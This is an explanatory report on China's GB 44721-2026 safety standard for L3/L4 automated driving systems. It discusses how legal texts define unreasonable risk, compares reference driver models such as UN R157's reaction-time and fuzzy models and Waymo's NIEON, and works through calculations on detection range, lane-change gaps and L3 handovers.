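This turn can be an unreasonable risk for a robotaxi company even though people legally make it every day at the same risk per turn. A person who makes it once a day can expect a serious crash about once in 270 years, and may never think about it. A company whose cars make it 10,000 times a day can expect one every ten days. It can see the pattern in its records and end it with one change to its routing. The company's risk is unreasonable more because it is so easy to avoid than because the fleet is large.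 If the turn were the only way into a village, the same risk might well be acceptable.

### What the 2025 review found in European law

Nolte and colleagues, most of them control engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examined the concepts of safety and risk in UN Regulation No. 157, the EU regulation, German law and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. None of these texts properly defines either term, so the researchers inferred their meanings. They distinguished absolute notions of safety, which allow no risk, from relative ones, which allow a sufficiently low risk.

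The UN and EU texts consistently define risk relative to human driving, but they are vague about which harms count. Under Regulation No. 157, a company could compare its system with the careful driver on crashes, traffic violations or even effects on traffic flow. Unlike the EU regulation, Regulation No. 157 also does not tie the comparison to the system's operating domain. A manufacturer could therefore make a motorway system look safer than it is by comparing it with people driving on all kinds of roads.

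The German rules contradict each other. Under the ordinance for L4 vehicles, the authorities must revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would ban every vehicle, because no one can rule out such hazards in a complex machine. The provision on operating areas accepts the general level of risk typical of local traffic, while the provision on test cases requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A system exactly as safe as local traffic would therefore meet the operating-area provision, fail the test-case provision and lose its permit under the revocation provision.

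This is a close reading of legal wording, not a record of how German officials decide cases. It shows that a manufacturer and an authority could easily misunderstand each other, but not how often they do. According to the review, some of these questions may have to go to court.

Nolte and colleagues did not examine Chinese law, but two of their points also apply to it. The word "unreasonable" makes the Chinese condition relative, so it avoids the most serious part of the German problem. But Chinese, like German, has a single word for both safety and security (安全 in Chinese, *Sicherheit* in German). Read literally, "unreasonable safety risk" could include a hacker taking over the car. China has a separate mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity, so the overlap matters less in practice.

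The British Act came out best. It requires an "acceptably safe standard", which makes explicit that some risk will remain and lets developers balance safety against mobility. They need to do this because a car that stopped for every pigeon would be too cautious to be of much use. The review recommends that regulators choose wording that encourages developers to record why they balanced the two as they did.

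### The objection that officials decide

No number defines "unreasonable," so someone has to decide what it means. A company may spend years on a system without knowing where the limit lies, and if officials refuse approval, it may not learn how far it fell short. Two companies with equally good evidence could get different decisions. Sidley contrasts the draft UN rule, which sets no quantitative performance requirements, with American federal vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective.

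The usual reply is that no fixed number could cover every road and every design, which resembles the case for leaving the careful driver undefined. Under an invented limit of 30 injury crashes per 100 million km, a badly driven motorway truck could still comply, because motorways offer relatively few chances to injure anybody. A robotaxi in an old town full of scooters could exceed the same limit even if it drove better than any person. Separate limits for each type of road would help, but rain, darkness, speed and vehicle weight matter too, and a limit that suits today's sensors may be far too lenient in ten years.

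This reply is right about a single number, but officials should still give reasons. A manufacturer can state its acceptance criterion for each hazard before testing, and an authority that finds a criterion too weak can explain why. The UN rules make this easier by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. According to UN News, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

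In China the driver benchmark also limits officials' discretion over what counts as "unreasonable". Because both conditions apply, officials cannot approve an ADS that is less safe than the competent and attentive driver, even if they find its risk reasonable. Their discretion can only make approval harder. They might not use it, though. If they never found a risk unreasonable once a system had matched the driver, the car with radar could keep braking late.

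## Computer models of a careful driver

A reference driver model lets engineers calculate what a good driver would have done instead of arguing about it. They put a simulated human into a traffic conflict, such as another car cutting in, and see whether it crashes, then put the ADS into the same conflict. The ADS has to avoid every crash that the simulated human avoids. If the simulated human crashes too, the collision counts as unpreventable, and the ADS does not fail because of it.

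*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in more detail. Engineers use recordings of real traffic to find the range of conflicts that the ADS can reasonably be expected to meet, such as how closely other drivers cut in and at what speeds. They draw many specific cases from that range and run the simulated human through all of them to see which ones it crashes in. The ADS then goes through the same cases and should crash in fewer. Engineers use this method partly because road testing alone would take far too long. One estimate cited in the paper is that a vehicle would need 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it is about twice as good as German drivers at avoiding fatal crashes.

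Two well-known models are in an annex to UN Regulation No. 157, which covers L3 lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. Where the Regulation has no specific rule for a conflict, its 2021 wording (reproduced by Lexploria) requires the system to minimise the risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The amended text from UNECE applies the models to three conflicts: a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead; a cut-out, where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one; and a deceleration, where the car ahead brakes suddenly. Both models are guidance, and UNECE expects some systems to prevent collisions that the models class as unpreventable.

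### Whether GB 44721-2026 uses a driver model

Neither IGARR's outline of the early-2026 draft of GB 44721-2026 nor TechNode's list of topics in the final text includes a reference driver model. China is also not bound by Regulation No. 157, because it is not a party to the treaty behind that regulation.

The standard probably contains no computer model of a careful driver but allows manufacturers to use one. A manufacturer has to support its safety case with evidence, and simulations that compare a system with a careful driver are a familiar kind of evidence. A company that wants to rely on such a model should first check the final text, especially the annexes on L3 highway driving and on the safety case, where a required model or set of parameters would most likely appear.

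### The reaction-time model

According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023), Japan's delegation to the UN proposed the older of the two models. That model's simulated driver can brake but cannot steer.

Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the simulated driver ignores another car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared), the braking of an emergency stop on a dry road. When another car cuts in, the driver brakes only if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds.

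For a cut-out, the model uses the same 0.375 m and 0.4 seconds, and the modelled car follows no more than 2 seconds behind the car that leaves the lane. For a deceleration, the 0.4 seconds begin when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared.

Wang and colleagues trace the parameters to experiments in which trained drivers made emergency stops. They think this is the right kind of data, because everyday driving shows how people usually drive rather than how well they can drive. The Regulation gives no reasons for the values, which makes it hard for a company or an authority to judge whether those values would suit a different vehicle or country.

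### A cut-in at 60 km/h

If the modelled car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car starts to cut in at a steady 40 km/h, the gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second.

In the 1.15 seconds before the driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 6.4 m. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 2.9 m and the difference in speed falls to 3.3 metres per second. Full braking removes the remaining difference while the gap shrinks by a further 0.7 m. The driver therefore needs a gap of 9.97 m when the other car leaves its normal position in the lane.

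The general formula, for a closing speed Δ*v*, a delay *T*, a build-up time *t* and full braking *a*, is:

gap = Δ*v* × (*T* + *t*/2) + Δ*v*²/(2*a*) − *at*²/24

It holds as long as the closing speed is high enough for the braking to reach full strength. The Regulation also lists a higher braking value, 0.85 g, for when the two cars fully overlap, but using it throughout would save only about 20 cm.

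The delay makes much more difference. Suppose the other car cuts in 11 m ahead:

| Delay before braking | Gap needed | Result at 11 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 7.8 m | No crash |
| 1.15 s (the model's value) | 10.0 m | No crash |
| 1.65 s | 12.8 m | Crash |
| 2.15 s | 15.5 m | Crash |

With the model's own delay, the simulated driver avoids the collision, so it counts as preventable and the ADS must avoid it too. If the delay is half a second longer, the simulated driver hits the other car at a speed difference of about 17 km/h. The collision then counts as unpreventable, and an ADS that also hits the car can pass. A longer delay makes the test easier for the ADS, and the word "attentive" does not specify a delay, so whoever sets the delay decides how safe the ADS has to be.

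This calculation depends only on the difference in speed. The simulated driver needs the same 10 m at 120 km/h behind a car doing 100 km/h, although a careful person would want far more room in case the car ahead braked.

### The fuzzy safety model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the fuzzy safety model. Its simulated driver also responds only by braking, but it can brake early and gently. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous, so the driver can brake in proportion to the danger.

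In a cut-in, the model first compares the cars' paths. It finds a risk if the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the modelled car, and if:

sideways gap ÷ sideways speed < (gap ahead + both cars' lengths) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

In other words, the other car would reach the modelled car's path before the modelled car had gone completely past it.

If there is a risk, the model calculates two grades between 0 and 1. The proactive grade allows for the chance that the other car brakes hard. With the modelled car's speed *v* and the other car's speed *u* in metres per second, it uses two distances in metres:

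safe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *u*²/14 + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *u*²/14

The driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes at 4 m/s² comfortably or 6 m/s² at most, and assumes that the other car can brake at 7 m/s². Once both cars have stopped, 2 m should remain between them. The model subtracts this 2 m from the actual gap before comparing it with the safe and unsafe distances. The grade is 0 above the safe distance and 1 below the unsafe distance, and rises linearly as the gap shrinks from one to the other.

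The critical grade concerns a crash that will happen soon even if the other car keeps its speed. While the modelled car holds its own speed, the two distances are:

safe distance = 0.75Δ*v* + Δ*v*²/8

unsafe distance = 0.75Δ*v* + Δ*v*²/12

If the critical grade is 0, the driver brakes at 4 times the proactive grade. Otherwise, the driver brakes at 4 plus twice the critical grade, up to the maximum of 6. In both cases, braking starts after the 0.75 seconds and builds up at the same rate as in the reaction-time model.

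In the 60 km/h example, the proactive distances are 40.4 m and 26.8 m. The fuzzy driver therefore starts to slow down at a gap of about 42 m and reaches comfortable braking at about 29 m. It brakes harder only when the gap is below 8 m. The reaction-time driver does nothing until the cars are 11 m apart, when the time-to-collision falls to 2 seconds.

The same collision can be unpreventable under the reaction-time model and preventable under the fuzzy model. If the other car cuts in 9 m ahead, the reaction-time driver hits it while travelling about 14 km/h faster. The fuzzy driver needs a gap of at most 8.9 m to avoid the collision, even if it brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared, because it does not spend 0.4 seconds perceiving the risk. The Regulation allows guidance from either model, so a company with a weak system has a reason to prefer the reaction-time model.

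The fuzzy driver's early reactions can also look excessive. For example, a slower car 40 m ahead might start drifting towards the modelled car's lane at 20 cm per second, with a sideways gap of 1.6 m between them. If both cars are 4.5 m long, the gap would close in 8 seconds, but the modelled car would need almost 9 seconds to get past. The model therefore calculates a risk and brakes lightly, though a person might well take the drift for ordinary wandering.

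### How the description of a conflict changes the result

A simulated cut-in is usually simpler than a real one. The Regulation's approach describes it with a few numbers, including the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. These numbers leave out details of real driving, such as speeding up or hesitating halfway through a lane change.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much this matters. They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 decelerations from drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so they simulated each event ten times with following times from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They ran four driver models through the recorded movements and then through simplified versions of them, and checked whether the results matched.

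Simplified descriptions of the other car's movement often gave different results from the recorded movements. In the deceleration events, the Regulation's simplification missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. For cut-ins, the match improved when the description included the other car's acceleration. It usually became much worse when the description made the lane change instantaneous, because the modelled driver then had less time to react and failed in cases that were harmless in the recording. The best description also depended on the driver model and on whether failure was defined as a collision or just a very close approach.

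This gives a manufacturer some room to choose a favorable description, knowingly or not. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommended that the Regulation require companies to justify how they describe each scenario. That requirement would be just as useful for a Chinese safety case, because a company can pick a strict driver model and still make the test easy by smoothing out the other car's movements.

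The choice of driver model mattered even with the recorded movements. In 4,820 simulated decelerations, the reaction-time driver crashed 1,303 times and the fuzzy driver 15 times. The simulations included cars following 0.2 seconds behind another, which hardly any careful driver does, so these counts do not estimate how often people crash. The fuzzy driver has an advantage in such cases because it slows down when it is following too closely, even before the car ahead brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp's version of the reaction-time driver used a delay of 0.6 seconds once the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds. This differs from the steps in UNECE's text, so two teams can evidently build different driver models from the same regulation.

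### The two models against real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) provided a closer test. It compared both models with drivers who had avoided a crash in dangerous cut-ins, using events from SHRP2, the American collection of driving recordings.

The team reconstructed 38 near-crashes from video, radar and speed data. It excluded distracted drivers and, because neither model can steer, drivers who had steered to avoid a crash. It then removed each driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and used the models to determine when to brake. The other car followed its original path. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

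| | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the person | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The reaction-time driver crashed in three situations where an ordinary attentive person had not, and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. The model brakes only after a fixed delay, during which a car moving sideways at 1 metre per second covers 1.15 m. At 2 metres per second it covers 2.3 m, which puts it well into the lane. People react to the urgency of a fast lane change, but the model cannot. In 63% of the events, the person started braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for the reaction-time driver.

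The fuzzy driver avoided every crash but sometimes braked implausibly early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver did, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that such a driver could make the test too strict. If the model slows down for a slight drift that most good drivers would ignore, it may be out of danger when the other car suddenly swerves a second later. The test then counts the collision as preventable even though a competent human driver would have crashed.

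The researchers chose events in which nobody crashed, which may favour the people in the comparison, but this probably explains little of the result. Only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes, while the reaction-time driver crashed in three of 38. The difference in timing is less certain, because the researchers counted a person as reacting once the car's deceleration reached just 0.2 metres per second squared, and lifting a foot off the accelerator may be enough to cause that.

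The sample is small and American, and it covers only one of the Regulation's three conflicts. But it gives good reason not to use the reaction-time model alone as the standard for a competent and attentive driver in cut-ins. An ADS that performed only as well as that model could hit cars that ordinary drivers avoid. The fuzzy model's mistakes are easier to accept in a safety rule because they mostly burden the manufacturer, although needless braking can annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind.

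### Waymo's driver with eyes on the conflict

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, built a more demanding reference driver for its own tests, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). This driver is never drunk or tired and always watches the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists, because every driver looks away sometimes, if only to adjust the controls. The driver in the Chinese standard is unrealistically attentive in much the same way.

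Waymo fitted the NIEON model to recordings of human driving. One part models when the driver responds, and another models how the driver tries to avoid the collision. Unlike the two UN models, NIEON can steer. In each conflict, Waymo simulates braking alone, a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right, and keeps the best result. This gives NIEON a further advantage over a real driver, who has to choose a direction without knowing the outcome.

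Waymo groups the simulated conflicts by type and by who else is involved, and requires its system's results to be comparable to or better than NIEON's in each group, though not in every simulation. Good results with cars therefore cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians, as they could if the system were judged by its total. The groups do not reflect how often each conflict happens on the road, so the test does not produce a crash rate.

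To show that NIEON is a high benchmark, Kusano and colleagues cite a study that put it into reconstructions of real fatal collisions, in place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. However, some of the original drivers may have been drunk or looking away, so this result does not show how much better NIEON is than an ordinary attentive driver. It also does not show that NIEON reacts as people do, which Olleja and colleagues tested for the UN models.

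Waymo developed the benchmark it had to meet, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios need expert judgement. An authority that received such results in a safety case would need access to the model to repeat some of the simulations with a slightly slower driver and check whether the ADS still performed better.

### Newer models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to make driver models more realistic. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), by researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, uses a theory from neuroscience in which people act to reduce surprise and uncertainty. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that the BERTHA project in Europe has built models that represent the variety of human drivers. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),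 Zhang, Wang and Shum propose a "driver foundation model" that would be a benchmark for comfort, efficiency and energy use as well as safety.

A model that imitates the whole range of drivers is useful for filling a simulation with believable traffic, but to use it as a benchmark, somebody still has to pick out the competent and attentive drivers. For approval, a simpler model that everyone can inspect may be better than a more realistic one that only its developer understands. Software for the fuzzy safety model is openly available, but Waymo's US patent applications may cover techniques in the active inference paper, which could complicate their use in a public rule.

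### Judging conduct instead

The behaviour-based approach, which the UN guidance also permits, needs no simulated human. The assessor checks the ADS against a description of good driving.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) set out one model of careful driving in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. They criticise simulation tests for treating good driving as little more than avoiding crashes, since a car can park incompetently, across two spaces, without hitting anything. They take skills from traffic codes and official reports and link each one to ten qualities, such as anticipation, patience and communication. If bystanders are directing traffic after a crash, for example, the assessor would measure how soon the ADS detected them and how quickly it responded.

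The skills can cover far more of driving than cut-ins and sudden braking, including what happens before a conflict. Reference drivers have a serious gap there, because the modelled human in a typical simulation starts at the same speed as the ADS. In the earlier example of the child behind a parked van, the modelled human would also be doing 50 km/h and could also hit the child, in which case the collision would count as unpreventable. Under a conduct rule about speed beside parked vehicles, that speed would count as excessive even if no child appeared.

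Reddy and colleagues want to take the limits for each skill from data on "optimal driving", but somebody has to decide which driving counts as optimal. They had not yet tried the method in simulation. They also combine the results into an overall score, so an ADS could make up for poor awareness with great patience unless each skill had its own minimum.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes one possible method, in which expert assessors record their opinion of a person's driving during a session. Researchers then look for the range of distances and other measurements that the experts find acceptable. So far, the method has a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. Extending it to every kind of scenario and to the driving cultures of different countries would take much more work.

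Local expectations complicate the modelling of a careful driver. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation where Op den Camp and de Gelder work, describes driving as a form of social interaction. People expect fairness, politeness and short travel times as well as safety, and they weigh these differently from place to place. A gap that seems considerate in a Dutch town might lead other cars to cut in on a Chinese ring road. Britain's Department for Transport has commissioned research into what the public understands by a careful and competent driver, after industry consultation showed that the benchmark lacked a clear definition. Asking the public is sensible, though people may be better at recognising bad driving than at specifying how many metres of space a cyclist needs.

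Assessors still need judgement when they use numerical measures of safety, because the measure they choose partly determines which cars look safe. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures of how safely a vehicle drives behind another, including the fuzzy safety model and a measure based on Regulation No. 157. Pairs of measures scored 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

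Traffic law is the most obvious ready-made set of driving rules, and China is preparing to test against it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a separate mandatory standard on testing compliance with traffic rules went out for public comment on 3 September 2026. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require a vehicle to pass such a test when its maker applies for permission to sell it. One advantage of testing against traffic law is that the legislature has already set the rules. But a car can obey all of them and still drive badly, for example by braking so late at every red light that pedestrians jump back. Breaking a rule can also be right, as when a driver crosses a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry.

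Good conduct does not guarantee a good emergency stop. An ADS might keep generous gaps for a thousand hours and then take two seconds to recognise a car that cuts in sharply. Comparing it with a reference driver would reveal that weakness, provided the test included a sharp enough cut-in. The Chinese benchmark should therefore use conduct rules to judge speed, spacing and courtesy, and a reference driver to judge how the ADS responds when someone else makes a mistake. A manufacturer that uses only one method should have to explain how it covers the problems the other would have found.

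## The driving and handover rules written into the standard

GB 44721-2026 compares the ADS with an imaginary driver and also sets rules for what the car must do. The ministry's announcement gives no figures for these rules, and most published figures come from accounts of the June draft, not the final text.

The rules are mandatory. The Chinese technology channel 差评 (2026) points out in *开车可以不系安全带了？自动驾驶国标到底说了啥？* that 应, which can also mean "should", means "must" in a national standard.

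### Normal traffic

Under the June draft, an ADS must anticipate risks around it and drive so as to make dangerous situations less likely. 张 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* that the system must adjust its speed to the risk and keep a suitable longitudinal and lateral distance from other road users. It must also have a reasonable strategy for dangers in areas it cannot fully detect.

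The rule about undetected areas applies to the earlier example of the child behind a parked van, since the sensors cannot see behind the van. A company whose car passes the van at 50 km/h would have to defend that speed as a reasonable strategy. But the rule doesn't specify a speed, so an assessor and a company could disagree about whether 35 km/h is slow enough.

The February draft had blunter rules. According to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, which relies on an AI translation, the car's driving must not result in a collision, and the ADS must interact safely with others and comply with traffic law. An L3 system on a highway must also stay in its lane and avoid "unnecessary lane boundary crossing".

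The June draft lists the minimum manoeuvres a system must be able to perform. For L3, 张 names cruising in a lane, changing lanes and driving through intersections other than roundabouts. 差评 explains that this list applies to L3 systems that also drive in cities, which makes sense because a motorway has no ordinary intersections. An L4 system can qualify with a shorter or a longer list. The shorter list covers cruising, changing lanes and entering the next lane to get around an obstacle, which would suit a motorway truck. The longer list adds intersections, reversing and U-turns, which a robotaxi needs.

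### Danger and collisions

When a collision threatens, the February draft requires the ADS to minimise the overall risk and reduce the severity of any impact. If the collision happens, the car must stop. "Overall" suggests that the car is not allowed to protect only its own passengers. Suppose it cannot stop in time to avoid a braking van, and the only space to swerve into is a hard shoulder where somebody is changing a tyre. Hitting the van at 15 km/h would probably bruise the passengers, while swerving could kill the person on the shoulder, so the car should stay in its lane and brake.

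According to 张, the June draft would require manufacturers to explain in the user instructions how the ADS behaves when it cannot avoid a collision. A company that wanted its cars to favour their passengers would therefore have to disclose that choice or give users a false description.

The June draft also requires an alert to the people in the car after the ADS detects a collision. The alert must last at least until a user has acknowledged it or the ADS has finished switching off. Without the alert, a robotaxi passenger wearing headphones might not notice that the car had clipped a cyclist.

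### How far an L3 car must see

The most specific figures for L3 highway driving concern detection. 汽车显微镜 (2026), a car blogger, reports in *中国L3/L4自动驾驶新国标具体要求有哪些？* that the June draft requires a forward range of at least 50 m at speeds up to 60 km/h and at least 130 m at 120 km/h, rising in a straight line between them. A blog is a weak source for a legal requirement, but the figures can be compared with the distance a car needs to stop:

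distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, a car travels 16.7 m during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 111.1 m. The total is about 128 m, just inside the reported range.

| Speed | Reported minimum range | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 36 m |
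| 90 km/h | 90 m | 75 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m |

The match at 120 km/h makes the blogger's figure plausible but does not prove that the drafters used this formula. Sidley reports that the February draft tied an L3 system's speed to the car's detection range and how hard it can brake, and that the draft's lane-keeping rules came from UN Regulation No. 157. Under that regulation, a collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent it. A range of 130 m therefore lets a car at 120 km/h stop for a stationary lorry without an emergency manoeuvre.

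Emergency braking provides a reserve. On a dry road, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after the same delay stops in 86 m. Even if the system takes 1.5 seconds to identify the shape ahead as a lorry rather than a bridge, the car can stop in about 119 m.

Rain and spray use up this reserve. If spray cuts the detection range to 80 m, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 93 km/h. If the sensors still reach 130 m but the wet road allows comfortable braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the maximum is about 109 km/h. A car that kept to 120 km/h in such weather would be driving too fast to brake comfortably within its detection range, even if its sensors met the figure on a clear day.

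The reported sideways range is at least 9 m on each side of the car's centre line. With lanes 3.75 m wide, the far edge of the next lane is 5.6 m from the centre of the car. The remaining 3.4 m covers most of the lane beyond, so the ADS can detect another vehicle about to move into the same gap from the opposite side.

### Lidar and perfect recognition

In June, a rumour spread that the standard would make lidar compulsory. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and many Chinese cars with advanced driver assistance carry it. According to the rumour, the rules banned camera-only systems and required cameras and radar for L3 systems, and lidar as well for L4 systems (Ian, 2026, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*).

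The draft did not specify any sensor hardware. Yu Tao, a vice president of the carmaker XPeng, publicly rejected a rumour to the contrary on 20 June, saying that the text did not mention lidar. In *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布*, 袁 (2026) reports that Cui Dongshu of the China Automobile Dealers Association said after the standard was issued that it does not dictate the choice of sensors either.

汽车显微镜 also rejects the rumour but argues that the safety goals will force companies to combine different kinds of sensor anyway. It reasons that an L3 car needs at least two kinds because low sun or heavy rain can defeat cameras, and that an L4 car needs a third because nobody is there to help. The forecast is reasonable, and some companies will probably combine sensors this way. But a company can meet the requirement without lidar if it can show that its cameras see far enough at night and that the car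 stays safe when glare blinds them.

An ADS can meet the benchmark without perfectly recognizing everything on the road. A competent driver often cannot tell whether a dark shape ahead is a plastic bag or a rock, and slows down until they can. The standard also allows for limits on detection in its rule on areas that the ADS cannot fully detect. If an ADS mistakes a cargo tricycle for a motorcycle but leaves it enough room and passes at a sensible speed, the mistake does no harm.

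Some recognition errors break the rules. If a competent driver would have seen a pedestrian under a street lamp and the ADS did not, the company cannot excuse the collision by saying that no sensor is perfect.

### The gap behind a lane change

An L3 car that changes lanes must not force the car behind to brake hard. According to 汽车显微镜, the June draft limits that braking to 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Regulation No. 157 has the same limit and also requires the gap between the two cars to be at least the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second.

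Suppose the L3 car is driving at 100 km/h and wants to move into a lane where another car is approaching at 150 km/h. The difference in speed, Δ*v*, is 13.9 metres per second. The gap has to cover the distance lost before the other driver brakes, the distance lost during braking, and the one second that must remain:

gap = Δ*v* × *t* + Δ*v*²/(2 × 3) + *v* × 1 s

Braking uses up 32.2 m, and the L3 car travels 27.8 m in one second. If the other driver brakes at once, the gap must be about 60 m. Each second of delay adds 13.9 m:

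| Delay before the other driver brakes | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 67 m |
| 1 s | 74 m |
| 1.5 s | 81 m |

The rear sensors have to reach further than this, because a careful driver signals before changing lanes. If the L3 car signals for three seconds, the other car gets almost 42 m closer. With a delay of one second, the sensors therefore have to confirm that the lane is clear for about 115 m behind the L3 car when it starts to signal.

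The L3 system has to allow for a car approaching at 150 km/h, as a competent driver would, even though China's motorway limit is 120 km/h. A gap of 38 m would be enough if the approaching car kept to the limit, but a system that assumed every car did so would pull out in front of the speeding car with about half the space it needed.

The sideways movement must also be smooth. A car that accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² until it is halfway across a 3.75 m lane, then slows at the same rate, takes 3.9 seconds to cross. At 2 m/s², it takes 2.7 seconds, but the passengers feel a stronger push and the driver behind has less time to notice. The limit on sideways acceleration therefore affects other road users as well as passenger comfort.

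### System failure and leaving the design operating conditions

The ADS must continuously monitor whether it is still within its design operating conditions, according to a June report by Internet Info Agency (2026). Some departures from these conditions are easy to predict. If a motorway system's map shows that the motorway ends in 2 km, the system has 72 seconds at 100 km/h to hand over to the driver. Others happen without warning, such as when a cloudburst starts suddenly or a driver distracted by a passenger unfastens the seat belt.

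A failure is harder to handle because the car may lose some of the equipment it needs to stay safe during the handover. The June draft requires manufacturers to specify how the car limits the risk when the system fails. 汽车显微镜 reports that the car must have a strategy for slowing down, switching off or falling back on something else when its sensors deteriorate.

An ADS that needs to switch off must keep driving while the driver prepares to take over. If an L3 driver has ten seconds to do so at 120 km/h, the car covers 333 m in that time, more than two and a half times its required detection range. It may meet an obstacle that it could not yet detect when it issued the intervention request. Whatever has failed, enough of the system must therefore still work to detect obstacles, steer and brake for those ten seconds. In practice, this requires backup equipment, such as a second power supply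 for the brakes.

An L4 system has to do the same without a driver to hand over to. A robotaxi that reaches the edge of its permitted district turns back or parks. If it loses a camera and can no longer drive safely, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### The L3 handover

The handover rules apply before the ADS requests a takeover, because someone must be able to respond. Sun Hang told 唐 that an L3 system must monitor whether the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also use at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, to judge whether the driver is able to take over, and each judgement may take no more than 30 seconds. Sun gave these figures after the standard was issued, so they are more reliable than those from the draft. 电子技术应用's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) confirms that the final text covers whether the driver is in the seat, belted and able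 to drive.

Two indicators are better than one because either can fail. Sunglasses may hide the driver's eyes, but a camera can still detect the head dropping. The 30 seconds are fairly generous, since a driver who falls asleep at 120 km/h could travel a kilometre unnoticed. The ADS is driving meanwhile, so the sleep is harmless unless something goes wrong before the system detects that the driver is asleep.

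Under the June draft's general rules on alerts, the intervention request must be one that the intended user will notice in every operating state and cannot misunderstand. It must combine light, sound and touch where necessary. A small dashboard icon, for example, would not be enough for a user looking out of the side window.

The driver then has time to look up, understand the traffic and take the controls. 汽车显微镜 reports a minimum of ten seconds in the June draft, and Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, gave 袁 the same figure in August. Discussions of L3 handovers also mention four seconds. Both figures appear in Regulation No. 157. The car must strengthen its warning within four seconds of starting it, and must give the driver at least ten seconds before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. The Chinese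 figures probably have the same meaning, given how much the draft borrowed from that regulation.

A third, similar figure comes from the separate standard on driver assistance. Under that standard, the car warns drivers after their hands have been off the wheel for ten seconds, according to the headline of 陈's *智驾新国标明年落地：脱手10秒就警告，三次违规禁用半小时* (2026). A Level 2 driver is still driving, so letting go of the wheel is already a lapse. At Level 3, the driver may let go and has ten seconds to take back control after a request.

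At 100 km/h, a handover that gets no response could go like this:

| Time | What the car does | Distance since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Issues the intervention request | 0 m |
| 4 s | Has strengthened the warning, for example by shaking the seat | 111 m |
| 10 s | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre | 278 m |
| 24 s | Stands still, after braking at 2 metres per second squared | 471 m |

Reaching the side of the road may take longer. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on the Malaysian car site paultan.org, reports that the February draft required an L3 car to be able to change lanes and park clear of traffic if, for example, the driver had a stroke. A car in the middle lane of a motorway would have to find a gap in the slow lane, then pull onto the shoulder. Even a car that never changed lanes in normal driving would need good rear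 sensors to do this.

The article concludes that such an L3 system comes close to Level 4, and this is largely true for the few minutes of the manoeuvre. But Sun described stopping at the roadside as the goal (目标) of the L3 manoeuvre, which suggests that a car in a tunnel with no shoulder may stop in its lane if it has no better option.

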